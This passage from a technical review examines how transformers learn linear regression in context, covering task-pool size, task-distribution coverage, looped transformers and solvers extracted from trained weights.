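| 40 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 1.56 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

A summing layer gets worse with extra examples because they make its fixed step too long, and at 60 examples it is worse than always predicting zero. An averaging layer keeps improving but can't get below 0.13. Softmax attention averages, so it avoids the overshoot, but extra examples make it harder for a head to copy from one position, because the head has to put nearly all its weight there. In the earlier example, a score gap of 5 gave one position among 40 79 per cent of the weight, but it would give one among 400 only 27 per cent.

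### Context length relative to dimension

The number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows with the dimension $d$. For a single linear attention layer trained and tested on $n$ noiseless examples, the relative error is $1 - n/(n+d+1)$. It is 0.34 for 40 examples in 20 dimensions and 0.33 for 400 in 200 dimensions, but 0.83 for 40 in 200. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* accounts for this by letting the context length and the number of distinct training tasks grow in proportion to $d$, and the number of training prompts in proportion to $d^2$. The faster growth in prompts makes sense because the layer has to learn a matrix with about $d^2$ entries.

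In this regime, adding examples to the context lowers the error at some lengths and raises it at others. Extra examples can't raise the expected error of the Bayes-optimal predictor, and they don't raise the error in the formula above, which assumes unlimited training prompts and equal context lengths in training and testing. The increase must therefore come from limited training data or from a mismatch between the two lengths.

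The paper also finds double descent, but as the number of training prompts changes, not the number of examples in the context. The layer fits its training prompts exactly, much as least squares fits 20 noisy labels in 20 dimensions. Such a peak reflects how training fitted the layer's weights, and is not evidence of whether the trained layer runs least squares on a prompt. Simulations in the paper suggest that its conclusions also hold for full transformers with softmax attention.

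## How do the training tasks decide what is learnt?

Most networks in the earlier experiments received a new weight vector in every training prompt. If every prompt instead uses one of $M$ fixed weight vectors, ridge regression no longer minimises the training loss, because a predictor can do better by exploiting the fact that only those $M$ vectors occur. If a network still matches ridge regression, its low training loss can't explain the match, although it could for networks trained on unlimited tasks.

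### The best predictor for a finite pool

Let the pool contain $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(M)}$, all equally likely, and let the noise be normal with variance $\sigma^2$. After $n$ examples, Bayes' rule gives each vector a probability

$$p_m \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^n \bigl(y_i - x_i^\top w^{(m)}\bigr)^2\right).$$

The Bayes-optimal predictor averages the vectors in the pool with these weights, $\hat w = \sum_m p_m w^{(m)}$, and predicts $x_\star^\top \hat w$. We call this predictor the pool average, though Raventós and colleagues call it the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator.

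Suppose the pool has two vectors, $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. The context is the familiar example $x = (1,1)$ with $y = 2$, and the query is $(1,0)$. The vector $(2,0)$ fits the example exactly, while $(0,1)$ misses by 1. Their weights are proportional to 1 and $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$, which normalize to 0.88 and 0.12. The weighted average of the pool is $(1.76, 0.12)$, which predicts 1.76 for the query. Ridge regression with $\lambda = 0.25$ predicts 0.89.

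If the label came from $(2,0)$, the right answer is 2, and the pool average is much closer to it than ridge regression is. But the label could also have come from $(1,1)$, which is not in the pool, and then the right answer is 1. A second example from that rule, $x = (1,-1)$ with $y = 0$, raises the total squared errors of the two pool vectors to 4 and 2. This gives $(0,1)$ 98 per cent of the weight and lowers the pool average's prediction to 0.04, while ridge regression still predicts 0.89. With many examples whose inputs are standard normal, ridge regression approaches the right answer, while the pool average puts nearly all its weight on $(0,1)$, the pool vector nearest to $(1,1)$, and its prediction approaches 0.

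### From the pool average to ridge regression

Raventós and colleagues drew pools of weight vectors from a standard normal distribution, varying the pool size, and trained an 8-layer transformer on each pool. The inputs had 8 dimensions, each prompt contained 16 input-output pairs, and the noise variance was 0.25. Every prompt had new inputs and new noise, so only the weight vectors repeated. In the main runs, they trained each network on 128 million prompts. They tested each network on weight vectors from its pool and on new ones from the same normal distribution.

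With up to about 64 tasks in the training pool, the network's error tracked that of the pool average, and it could not solve new tasks. With larger pools, its error on new tasks fell below the pool average's and approached that of ridge regression, while its error on pool tasks rose above the minimum.

Raventós and colleagues then trained on more prompts without enlarging the task pools. The extra training moved the predictions away from ridge regression for pools of about 1,000 to 16,384 tasks, but closer to it for pools of 32,768 or more. The threshold, meaning the pool size at which the effect of extra training reverses, was the same whether they doubled the number of training steps or the batch size. At a fixed amount of training, the network's behaviour changes gradually with the pool size.

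By a rough calculation, memorising 32,768 tasks and switching from ridge regression to the pool average would still have cut the network's loss after 15 examples by more than half. By then the pool average has nearly identified the right vector, while ridge regression has an expected squared error of about 0.3 on top of the noise variance of 0.25.

Approximate memorization of the pool doesn't explain the success on new tasks either. The distance from a new vector to the nearest of the 32,768 pool vectors is typically about a third of the new vector's length. Raventós and colleagues replaced each pool vector with a narrow normal distribution centred on it, tuned the width of these distributions for new tasks, and found that the network still outperformed the resulting predictor.

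They call this in-context learning "non-Bayesian" because the network departs from the Bayes-optimal predictor for the tasks it was trained on. Whether that label applies depends on the choice of prior, since ridge regression is Bayes-optimal for the normal distribution from which the pool was drawn. When they drew the pool from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, networks above the threshold matched the optimal predictor for that distribution instead. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the useful question is under which assumptions the behaviour is Bayesian.

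The threshold was roughly $2^{14}$ tasks in 8 dimensions, $2^{15}$ in 16 and $2^{16}$ in 32. The number of vectors needed to cover the space of tasks to a given precision grows exponentially with the dimension, so this slow growth is good evidence that the networks don't solve new tasks by finding similar stored ones.

The threshold also depends on the network and its training. For a 4-layer network, it was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making the network wider or deeper raised it. Stronger weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions less accurate.

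### A layer too small to memorise

A single layer of linear attention cannot store a large pool of training tasks. In 8 dimensions, its matrix has 64 entries, enough to store eight weight vectors. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, asked how many tasks such a layer needs to find its best matrix. In their analysis, each task appears in only one training prompt, so the number of tasks equals the number of prompts.

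After training on $T$ tasks, the layer's expected loss exceeds its minimum by at most about $d^2/T$, ignoring constants and logarithms. This bound is for the worst case, in which the inputs vary equally in every direction. If a few directions account for most of the variance, the bound can be much smaller, because fewer of the layer's entries matter.

Wu and colleagues also prove that the best layer comes close to optimally tuned ridge regression when test contexts are about as long as training contexts. Their theorem assumes that the noise variance is at least comparable to the variance of the noiseless labels. Ridge regression itself makes large errors with that much noise, so the theorem is consistent with the large error that a single layer leaves on noiseless problems.

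The layer's match with ridge regression also weakens when the test context differs in length from the training contexts. If the input variances fall as $1/i^2$ and the test context is a quarter as long as in training, the layer's excess error is about twice that of ridge regression, ignoring constant factors. Few tasks are enough to fit the layer's constants, but the layer still depends on those constants however many tasks it is trained on.

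### Ridge-like behaviour that fades

A network may make different predictions early in training than it does at the end. Panwar and colleagues had noticed that, for some pool sizes, the error on new tasks falls and then rises during training. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, using 2-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters. The problems again had 8 dimensions and 16 pairs, but the noise variance was 0.125.

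| Tasks in the pool | Course of training | Predictions at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Very few | Straight towards the pool average | Pool average |
| 16 to 128 | Towards ridge regression, then away from it | Pool average |
| 182 and 256 | Towards ridge regression, then partly away | In between |
| 362 or more | Straight towards ridge regression | Ridge regression |

Carroll and colleagues recorded each network's predictions on 512 fixed prompts throughout training, then looked for the main directions in which these predictions varied across all the networks. The second direction tracked the difference between the pool average and ridge regression. The predictions of networks with intermediate-sized pools moved towards ridge regression before turning back. The two directions together captured only 27.5 per cent of the variation.

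Ridge regression was the better match here from 362 tasks upward, far below the thresholds that Raventós and colleagues found. Limited storage can't explain the difference, because the 8-layer network has only about 1.6 million parameters by a rough count. The two groups also defined their thresholds differently, one by the final predictions and the other by the effect of extra training. Either way, the regression problem alone does not determine the threshold.

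The same pattern may occur elsewhere. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a transformer whose strategy changed during training on a task it could solve from its weights or from the context. The paper warns that a strategy that looks stable at one point in training may change later.

### A trade-off between fit and complexity

Carroll and colleagues explain the fading with a result from Bayesian statistics. After $t$ training samples, a solution with average loss $\ell$ and complexity $c$ has a score of about

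$$t\,\ell + c\log t ,$$

and the solution with the lower score is more probable. The loss term grows faster than the complexity term, so a simple but less accurate solution can win early and lose later. Suppose the pool average has a loss lower by 0.01 and a complexity higher by 10. It then overtakes ridge regression at about 9,100 samples. If a larger pool shrinks the loss gap to 0.001, this takes about 117,000 samples.

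To test the explanation, they estimated a network's complexity from how quickly the loss rises around its final weights. For small pools, the estimate rose with the number of tasks and exceeded that of the ridge-like networks at about the pool sizes where fading began. It unexpectedly levelled off above 32 tasks, perhaps because networks trained on more tasks than that approximated the pool average incompletely.

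The theory concerns probabilities over weights, while the networks were trained by gradient steps. It also implies that networks should always end up computing the pool average, yet those above the threshold never moved back towards it. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether the cause is limited capacity, too little training, a loss of flexibility during training or a real difference between gradient training and the learning the theory describes.

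Wurgaft and colleagues turn a similar trade-off into numerical predictions. They model a network's output as a mixture of the pool average and ridge regression. The log odds of the pool average after training time $t$ are

$$\gamma\, t^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K ,$$

where $\Delta L$ is its advantage in training loss and $\Delta K$ is its extra cost in complexity. They estimate complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. The pool average has to include the whole pool, so its cost rises with every task, while that of ridge regression stays the same. With $\alpha = 0.5$, halving the loss advantage quadruples the time until the pool average takes over.

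The model has three fitted constants, one of them inside $\Delta K$. On regression it explained an average of 97 per cent of the variance in the networks' predictions. Such a high figure is easier to reach than it looks, because the two predictors agree closely on pool tasks once the context is long. A better test is the correlation of 0.99 between the predicted mixing weights and the networks' relative distance from the two predictors, which the fit did not use. Even so, a mixture model that fits the outputs well does not show that the network contains two separate procedures.

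Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute that networks above the threshold only move towards ridge regression. In their experiment with large pools, the networks kept drifting slowly towards the memorising predictor. However, that experiment used a different task, estimating the proportions of balls in an urn. Raventós and colleagues trained their small regression network for four times as long, up to 2 million steps, and saw no such drift above the threshold.

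### How much of the task space must training cover?

The pools above came from a distribution that covers every direction. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) instead trained each network on 10-dimensional weight vectors of length 1, all within an angle $\phi$ of a fixed pole. They drew a new vector from this cap for every prompt, so the number of tasks was unlimited.

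With noiseless labels, networks trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well inside the cap and poorly outside it. Networks trained on wider caps had low errors on the whole sphere, including for vectors almost opposite the pole. With noise variance 0.25, the threshold was about 135°.

The missing region is smaller than these angles suggest. In 10 dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so a 120° cap contains nearly all of it.

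| Angle of the cap | Share of the sphere covered | Squared distance from the opposite pole to the nearest training task |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 50% | 2.00 |
| 105° | 78% | 1.48 |
| 120° | 94% | 1.00 |
| 135° | 99.3% | 0.59 |

The networks still extrapolated. If training covers a 120° cap, using the nearest training task to predict for a task at the opposite pole gives a squared error of 1, no better than always predicting zero. The networks did far better there than a Bayesian predictor that assumed all tasks lay in the cap, which would have an error of about 1 with a long context.

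At 90°, one of the smaller angles where the networks failed, the cap is a hemisphere, so every vector outside it is the negative of one inside. The three textbook algorithms reverse their predictions when every label changes sign, so their errors would be the same on both halves of the sphere. The networks' errors differed between the halves, so the networks trained on a hemisphere can't have been running any of these algorithms, even though they had unlimited tasks to learn from.

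Specialising helped the networks beat least squares on short contexts inside caps of up to about 90°, because they could exploit the limited range of tasks. Beyond the transition, their errors resembled those of least squares but did not fall to zero after 10 examples. Networks trained on caps of 45° or more also handled weight vectors shorter than 1, although every training vector had length 1.

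Goddard and colleagues then varied the width of the cap and the number of tasks together, training 480 networks on pools of 4 to 2,048 task vectors. Some networks succeeded only on the tasks in their pool, some also succeeded on new tasks within the cap, and some succeeded on the whole sphere. The effect of each kind of variety depended on the other, but the earlier experiments had shown that unlimited tasks from a narrow cap do not make up for missing directions.

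### Alignment, heavy tails and mixtures

Training tasks must not only cover every direction but also vary enough along each one. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) derive the error of a linear attention layer when the task weights have different covariances in training and testing. In their main example, the inputs have 120 dimensions, the context has 240 examples, and the variance of the weights falls steadily from the first direction to the last.

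In a calculation for unlimited training data, the layer that is best for its training tasks multiplies the true weight by about 0.79 along the strongest direction but by only 0.03 along the weakest, which it therefore almost ignores. Letey and colleagues found that enlarging the pool steadily lowered the error when the test tasks matched the training tasks, but could raise it when they matched poorly. They report that their measure of alignment also predicts the error of nonlinear transformers, and prove for the linear model that training on the test distribution is not always best.

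The frequency of extreme tasks also matters. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) compares distributions whose tails shrink at different rates. A standard normal weight practically never exceeds 10 in size, but a weight from Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom does so about once in 500 draws. The paper's theory implies that heavier tails make it easier to identify the right task after a shift, but harder to generalise from limited training data, because rare extreme tasks make the training loss less reliable. The experiments include random processes in time, so it remains uncertain how much heavy tails would help a regression transformer with large labels.

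A theorem by Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, helps to explain why tails matter. They study networks trained on a mixture of easy and hard regression tasks, and show that a large enough network with enough training can adapt to the difficulty of a new one. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the network's excess loss over the Bayes-optimal predictor in training, and let $R$ be a limit on the size of the noiseless answers. For a new distribution of tasks $\mu$ and a training distribution $\pi$, the error is at most

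$$4R\sqrt{\bigl(\chi^2(\mu,\pi)+1\bigr)\,\mathcal{E}}$$

plus twice the error of the Bayes-optimal predictor on the new tasks. The divergence $\chi^2(\mu,\pi)$ is large when $\mu$ favours tasks that are rare under $\pi$. If the test uses only a kind of task that made up 1 per cent of training, $\chi^2 + 1$ is 100 and the first term becomes ten times as large. If the test includes tasks that training excluded, the divergence is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

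The divergence can be infinite even when training excluded no possible weights. For normally distributed weights, it is infinite when their standard deviation in testing is at least 1.41 times that in training. The theorem assumes bounded answers, so it doesn't directly cover normal weights, but the calculation shows how small an increase in spread can make this kind of guarantee useless when the training distribution has thin tails. If the training distribution has heavy tails, the divergence is finite for any normal test distribution.

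Training can also include or omit whole classes of functions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, tested a GPT-2-style model on functions from outside its training classes. The model behaved as if it were fitting a function from its training classes to the examples, favouring functions with low error on the test context. A model limited to straight lines through the origin, for instance, can do no better on $y = x^3$ with standard normal inputs than predict $3x$. This leaves 40 per cent of the labels' mean square unexplained, however many examples the prompt contains. Adding cubic functions to training would fix this case, but not the same problem with other classes left out of training.

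### A general rule or a wider region?

Networks trained on enough tasks do more than retrieve stored answers. They can solve new tasks, although their training loss is higher than it could be. The number of training tasks they need grows slowly with the dimension. A network trained without tasks from one end of the sphere can still solve tasks there.

But the new tasks in the pool experiments come from the same distribution as the pool. In 8 dimensions, most of them are weighted averages of the vectors in a pool of 32,768, so success on them is a form of interpolation. Raventós and colleagues also found that networks above the threshold closely match networks trained on unlimited tasks in both weights and predictions. Training on unlimited tasks did not prevent the earlier failures on large labels and missing input directions, so training on a large finite pool is unlikely to prevent them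 either.

The evidence therefore suggests that transformers can handle a wider range of tasks than those they were trained on, but not every task. Within that range, a transformer can combine examples in ways that it could not by recalling a stored task. The range depends on which directions, sizes and kinds of function the training tasks include, and adding more tasks of the same sort does little to widen it.

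## Can a network be trained to solve regression on any data?

Training a transformer on more varied tasks widens the range of problems it can solve, but no set of training distributions covers every regression problem. Some researchers have instead changed the network or the way it learns, hoping that training will then produce a solver for any data. In each attempt, they build in part of the solver, so only the rest is evidence of what training can find.

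### Two properties of a numerical solver

Liu and colleagues ask for numerical generality, which the first section introduced, and machine precision, which means an error no larger than the computer's rounding causes. Textbook solvers have both properties. Liu and colleagues used 32-bit arithmetic, which has a relative rounding error of about $10^{-7}$, so a good solver should reach a mean squared error of around $10^{-14}$.

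Their test problems were small and noiseless, with 20 examples in 5 dimensions, and the network had to output the five weights. Every context had enough examples to determine the weights, so short contexts didn't add unavoidable error to the training loss, unlike in Garg and colleagues' set-up. Adding layers at first reduced the error of softmax transformers faster than adding steps does for gradient descent, but the improvement then levelled off. Networks with 32 and 64 layers differed very little, and the lowest error was around $10^{-8}$. At that level, the output is accurate to about four decimal places, but the error is almost a million times what rounding alone would cause.

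Lack of depth is an unlikely explanation. If the singular values of $X$ lie between 1 and 5, about 200 gradient steps reduce the error in the weights to $10^{-7}$ of its initial size, and Newton's iteration needs only about 8. Giannou and colleagues' construction uses two layers per Newton step, so about 16 layers would be enough.

To test generality, Liu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on inputs with singular values between 1 and 5. They then kept the inputs the same and made the true weights, and so the labels, ten times as large. This change would multiply the squared error of any method linear in the labels by 100. The transformer's squared error rose by a factor of about $10^8$, while gradient descent with a fixed number of steps stayed at about the same order of precision. Naim and colleagues also found that transformers fail on large labels, but in this test the inputs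 can't be the cause because they didn't change.

### Why multiplication is difficult

Gradient descent and Newton's method need only three operations: copying numbers between positions, applying a fixed linear map, and multiplying two numbers from the prompt. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on each operation separately. Two-layer transformers learned copying and linear maps with an error of $10^{-8}$, but even eight-layer transformers reached only $10^{-6}$ on multiplication. Wider networks and extra attention heads helped little. Training a one-layer network for 1,000 times as long reduced its error by a factor of only 100 to 1,000.

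They also prove that one softmax attention head can't square every number exactly, by setting all the inputs but one to zero and showing that no choice of weights works. A shorter argument is that the head returns a weighted average of values, each a linear function of the input. An average can't exceed the largest value, so the output grows at most in proportion to the inputs, whereas a square quadruples when its input doubles.

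The theorem covers only a single attention layer with unbounded inputs, so a deeper network could still multiply accurately within a limited range, as the GeLU construction does. The feed-forward blocks in these transformers use ReLU, so they can only approximate a curve with straight pieces. The evidence that multiplication limits precision in practice comes from the experiments, not the theorem.

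Liu and colleagues therefore turned to networks made entirely of polynomials. Their main example, BaseConv, computes two linear functions of the sequence in each layer, mixes positions in one of them, and multiplies the two entry by entry. One layer can perform any of the three operations exactly. With weights set by hand, BaseConv networks of up to 100 layers ran gradient descent to an error of about $10^{-13}$.

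However, polynomial layers can't divide. In *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, layer normalisation does the division. Without it, a network has to approach the answer through repeated multiplication.

### Training one step precisely

BaseConv can express gradient descent, but it did not learn to solve regression accurately when Liu and colleagues trained it directly on the task. Small BaseConv networks did as badly as transformers, and the largest had 100 times the error of transformers of the same size.

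They then made the task much easier. The prompt contained the examples and a current estimate $w$, and the network had to output the regression gradient, $X^\top(Xw - y)$, with training targets calculated from the formula. Ordinary training still stalled well short of machine precision, which they traced to noise in the training updates. Each update uses a random batch of problems. Once the error is tiny, different batches push the network's weights in different directions, so the updates largely cancel.

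Their remedy has two parts:

- They measure the cosine similarity between the updates that different batches call for. While the batches agree, the learning rate falls, which refines the weights. When agreement drops below a threshold, the rate rises again to move the network out of the region where it is stuck.
- They add a moving average of recent updates, which lowered the final error by a factor of up to 100,000.

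With this recipe, three-layer networks learnt the gradient with an error of around $10^{-13}$. Liu and colleagues then ran gradient descent using the network's output in place of the gradient. The solutions had about 100,000 times less error than those of their best transformer. On larger labels, BaseConv's accuracy also fell 10,000 times less than the transformer's.

The researchers supplied the loop, the step size and the starting point, and chose the gradient as the target. The network learnt only to compute the gradient from a context and an estimate. This is still a real result, because it learnt the formula from random examples precisely enough that errors didn't build up over many repetitions.

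The success depended on the architecture, although the training error did not show this. A three-layer linear attention network also learnt the gradient to near machine precision, yet it generalised about as badly as the transformer. Its estimates diverged when the weights were more than four times their usual size. Both networks can express the gradient exactly, so they differ in what they learnt.

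One possible reason is the degree of the polynomials. The gradient is linear in the labels and the estimate, but three BaseConv layers can produce terms of degree 8, and three layers of linear attention can produce terms of degree 27. Suppose training leaves an unwanted term of the highest degree, of size $10^{-7}$. If every variable in it grows fourfold, the term becomes 0.007 with BaseConv and about 2 billion with linear attention.

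### The distance to a complete solver

Liu and colleagues say that they did not learn gradient descent end to end. To get closer, they trained BaseConv to output the estimate after several steps of gradient descent. The error was $5 \times 10^{-13}$ for one step and $3 \times 10^{-10}$ for four, and training became unstable beyond four steps. Layer normalisation made deeper networks trainable but raised the error at least 1,000-fold for small numbers of steps. Their test problems can require about 200 steps, far more than four.

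They also tried the one-step method on a harder problem, predicting the solutions of simple differential equations from 25 examples. This reduces to least squares with a condition number of around $10^8$. A 12-layer transformer had an error of about $10^{-4}$. A BaseConv network, trained on gradients for these problems and applied up to 10,000 times, reached about $10^{-10}$. Its errors stayed close to those of true gradient descent when the equations changed, even in ways that made the inputs worse conditioned.

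Because the condition number is so large, 10,000 gradient steps barely change the estimate in the weakest directions. The error is still low because those directions hardly affect the predictions, so it doesn't show that the method recovered every weight. For larger initial conditions, the procedure ran out of iterations before it converged.

### Reusing one block

Another approach, the looped transformer, builds the repetition into the network by applying one block again and again, as von Oswald and colleagues' two-pass network did. In *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023) looped a single softmax layer on Garg and colleagues' 20-dimensional problems. It had a twelfth of the parameters of the 12-layer transformer and nearly matched its performance.

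Two of Yang and colleagues' design choices mattered. They add the original prompt to the current state before each pass. Without this, the error grew quickly once the network ran for more passes than in training. They also compute the loss on the last 15 of 20 passes instead of only the final one, which trains the network to predict well after each of those passes. The target is always the true label rather than a particular solver's estimate.

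Probes recovered $X^\top y$ and the least squares weights more accurately after each pass through the looped network, whereas in the standard transformer they worked best around the tenth layer. The looped network seems to refine its answer gradually. If so, running it longer should also improve the answer.

### Do more loops improve the answer?

When Yang and colleagues trained their looped network with enough passes, its predictions remained stable during passes beyond that number, but their error stayed well above zero. With only 12 training passes, the predictions got worse after the 12th. On sparse problems with 40 examples, the looped network had an error of 0.0006, compared with about $10^{-13}$ for least squares.

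A looped network can converge to the wrong answer. Suppose the true weight is $w$ and each pass moves an estimate halfway towards $0.99w$. The estimate converges quickly, but further passes never remove the last 1 per cent of error. Gradient descent on noiseless data stops moving only when its estimate $\hat{w}$ satisfies $X^\top(X\hat{w} - y) = 0$, but training doesn't force a looped network to stop at the same place.

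Yang and colleagues found mixed results on unfamiliar data. The looped network handled skewed input variances better than the standard one, and its error peak with noisy labels was smaller, as a slightly imprecise solver's would be. But it did worse when the inputs were three times their usual size. They conclude that it imitates an iterative method only on its training distribution.

A simpler looped network did benefit from extra passes. In *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) looped one layer of linear attention on 10-dimensional problems. They trained the network with only 2 or 5 loops, and its error kept falling as they added more after training, both on inputs like those in training and on inputs with a different covariance.

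Gatmiry and colleagues build most of the algorithm into the network's design. They fix almost every entry of the value matrix and train only a matrix $A$ and a vector $u$. If $u = 0$, each loop is a step of preconditioned gradient descent for any $A$. They prove that the best network has $u = 0$ and that, for long contexts, its $A$ is close to the inverse of the training covariance. They also prove that training gets close to this solution when the inputs have equal variance in every direction.

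The stored matrix limits what extra loops can do. Suppose the context is long and the inputs are $m$ times their usual size, so their covariance is $m^2$ times as large. Each loop then multiplies the error in the weights by $1 - m^2$. The table gives the size of the remaining error as a multiple of the initial error.

| Inputs multiplied by | 2 loops | 5 loops | 20 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.003 |
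| 1.25 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.00001 |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 87 |

Extra loops improve the answer when the inputs are less than 1.41 times their usual size and worsen it when they are larger. Gatmiry and colleagues' theorem requires the context's covariance to be less than twice the training covariance in every direction, although they write that the learnt method works for all problem instances. Short contexts can violate this condition even with data from the training distribution. For standard normal inputs in many dimensions, the largest eigenvalue of $X^\top X/n$ usually falls below 2 only when there are at least about six examples per dimension.

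The theorem about the best network also requires very long contexts. For $d = 10$ and 2 loops, it requires about 650 million examples, and this number grows exponentially with the number of loops. *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency* (2024) avoids this growth for well-conditioned examples. It proves that a linear looped transformer can reach an error proportional to $e^{-T/(2\kappa)}$ after $T$ loops, where $\kappa$ is the condition number. When $\kappa = 10$, this bound falls by a factor of ten every 46 loops.

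*Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) points out a further weakness in Gatmiry and colleagues' analysis. A single gradient step already achieves a loss of order $d^2/n$, which is better than their guarantee for many loops. The newer paper proves that the best network with two or more loops outperforms one layer, and that a number of loops proportional to $\log d$ makes the loss very small. These proofs concern the training distribution, so they don't remove the limit on larger inputs.

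### Reading a solver out of the weights

If a trained network depends on stored constants, researchers can extract its update rule and replace those constants with quantities computed from each new problem. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained linear attention networks to fill in missing blocks of matrices, a task that includes regression. Training used only the matrices and the correct entries. Afterward, the important weight matrices were almost diagonal and could be described with three numbers per layer. An explicit rule built from these numbers closely reproduced the network's activations at every layer.

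For regression with a single label, the rule is GD++, the method that von Oswald and colleagues had found in deep linear networks. Lutz and colleagues call their version EAGLE and prove that the number of steps it needs grows only with the logarithm of the condition number. In their tests on matrices with condition numbers from 100 to 100,000, it needed far fewer iterations than standard iterative methods.

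But EAGLE differs slightly from what the network learnt. At each step, EAGLE divides by the squared norm of the current matrix, so doubling the inputs makes no difference. The network instead uses a fixed divisor, tuned to the largest norm typical of a training batch. Along the strongest direction, a network layer multiplies the inputs by about $1 - s^2$, where $s$ is their size relative to that norm. Inputs at that norm shrink almost to zero, as intended, but inputs twice as large are multiplied by about $-3$ and grow. Lutz and colleagues added the correction for scale when they wrote down the algorithm, and their tests on new condition numbers used EAGLE, not the network.

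Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) later built rotation symmetry into the network in *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner*. Each layer randomly rotates the examples and the input coordinates, applies attention, and rotates the result back. They trained this softmax transformer, which has no feed-forward blocks or normalisation, on noiseless problems with 15 examples in 15 dimensions.

Training again produced a simple rule with two numbers per layer. Each layer multiplies the inputs and the labels by the same matrix $C$, so the true weights $w$ that satisfy $y = Xw$ also satisfy $Cy = CXw$. The layers also make the problem easier to solve, lowering the median condition number of $XX^\top$ from about 3,000 to below 10 at the best layer, although the training loss measured only prediction error. Replacing the network's learned weights with the two numbers per layer changed the squared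 error by 0.0064, where the labels have a variance of 1.

The rotations explain part of this simplicity, because they prevent a layer from relying on particular input directions. They don't force the layer to treat labels and inputs alike, so the layer must have learned to do so in training. In the simplified rule, $C$ depends only on the inputs and the rotation, which makes the predictions exactly proportional to the labels. The network would therefore pass the label-scaling test to the extent that the simplified rule describes the network.

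A network with this symmetry, like least squares, should have the same average error in Hill and colleagues' training subspace and in the orthogonal one. The symmetry does not ensure that the network handles rescaled inputs equally well, because the softmax depends on the size of their inner products.

To get a usable algorithm, Lutz and colleagues changed the rule considerably. Their version, RAPID, replaces attention with a correction based on the smallest off-diagonal entry in each row, uses faster rotations, and sets the step size by a formula. It improved the conditioning of all 31 matrices they took from a public collection and of four artificial families. These matrices differ greatly from the training problems, but RAPID has no trained weights, so its success doesn't show that the transformer would also succeed on them.
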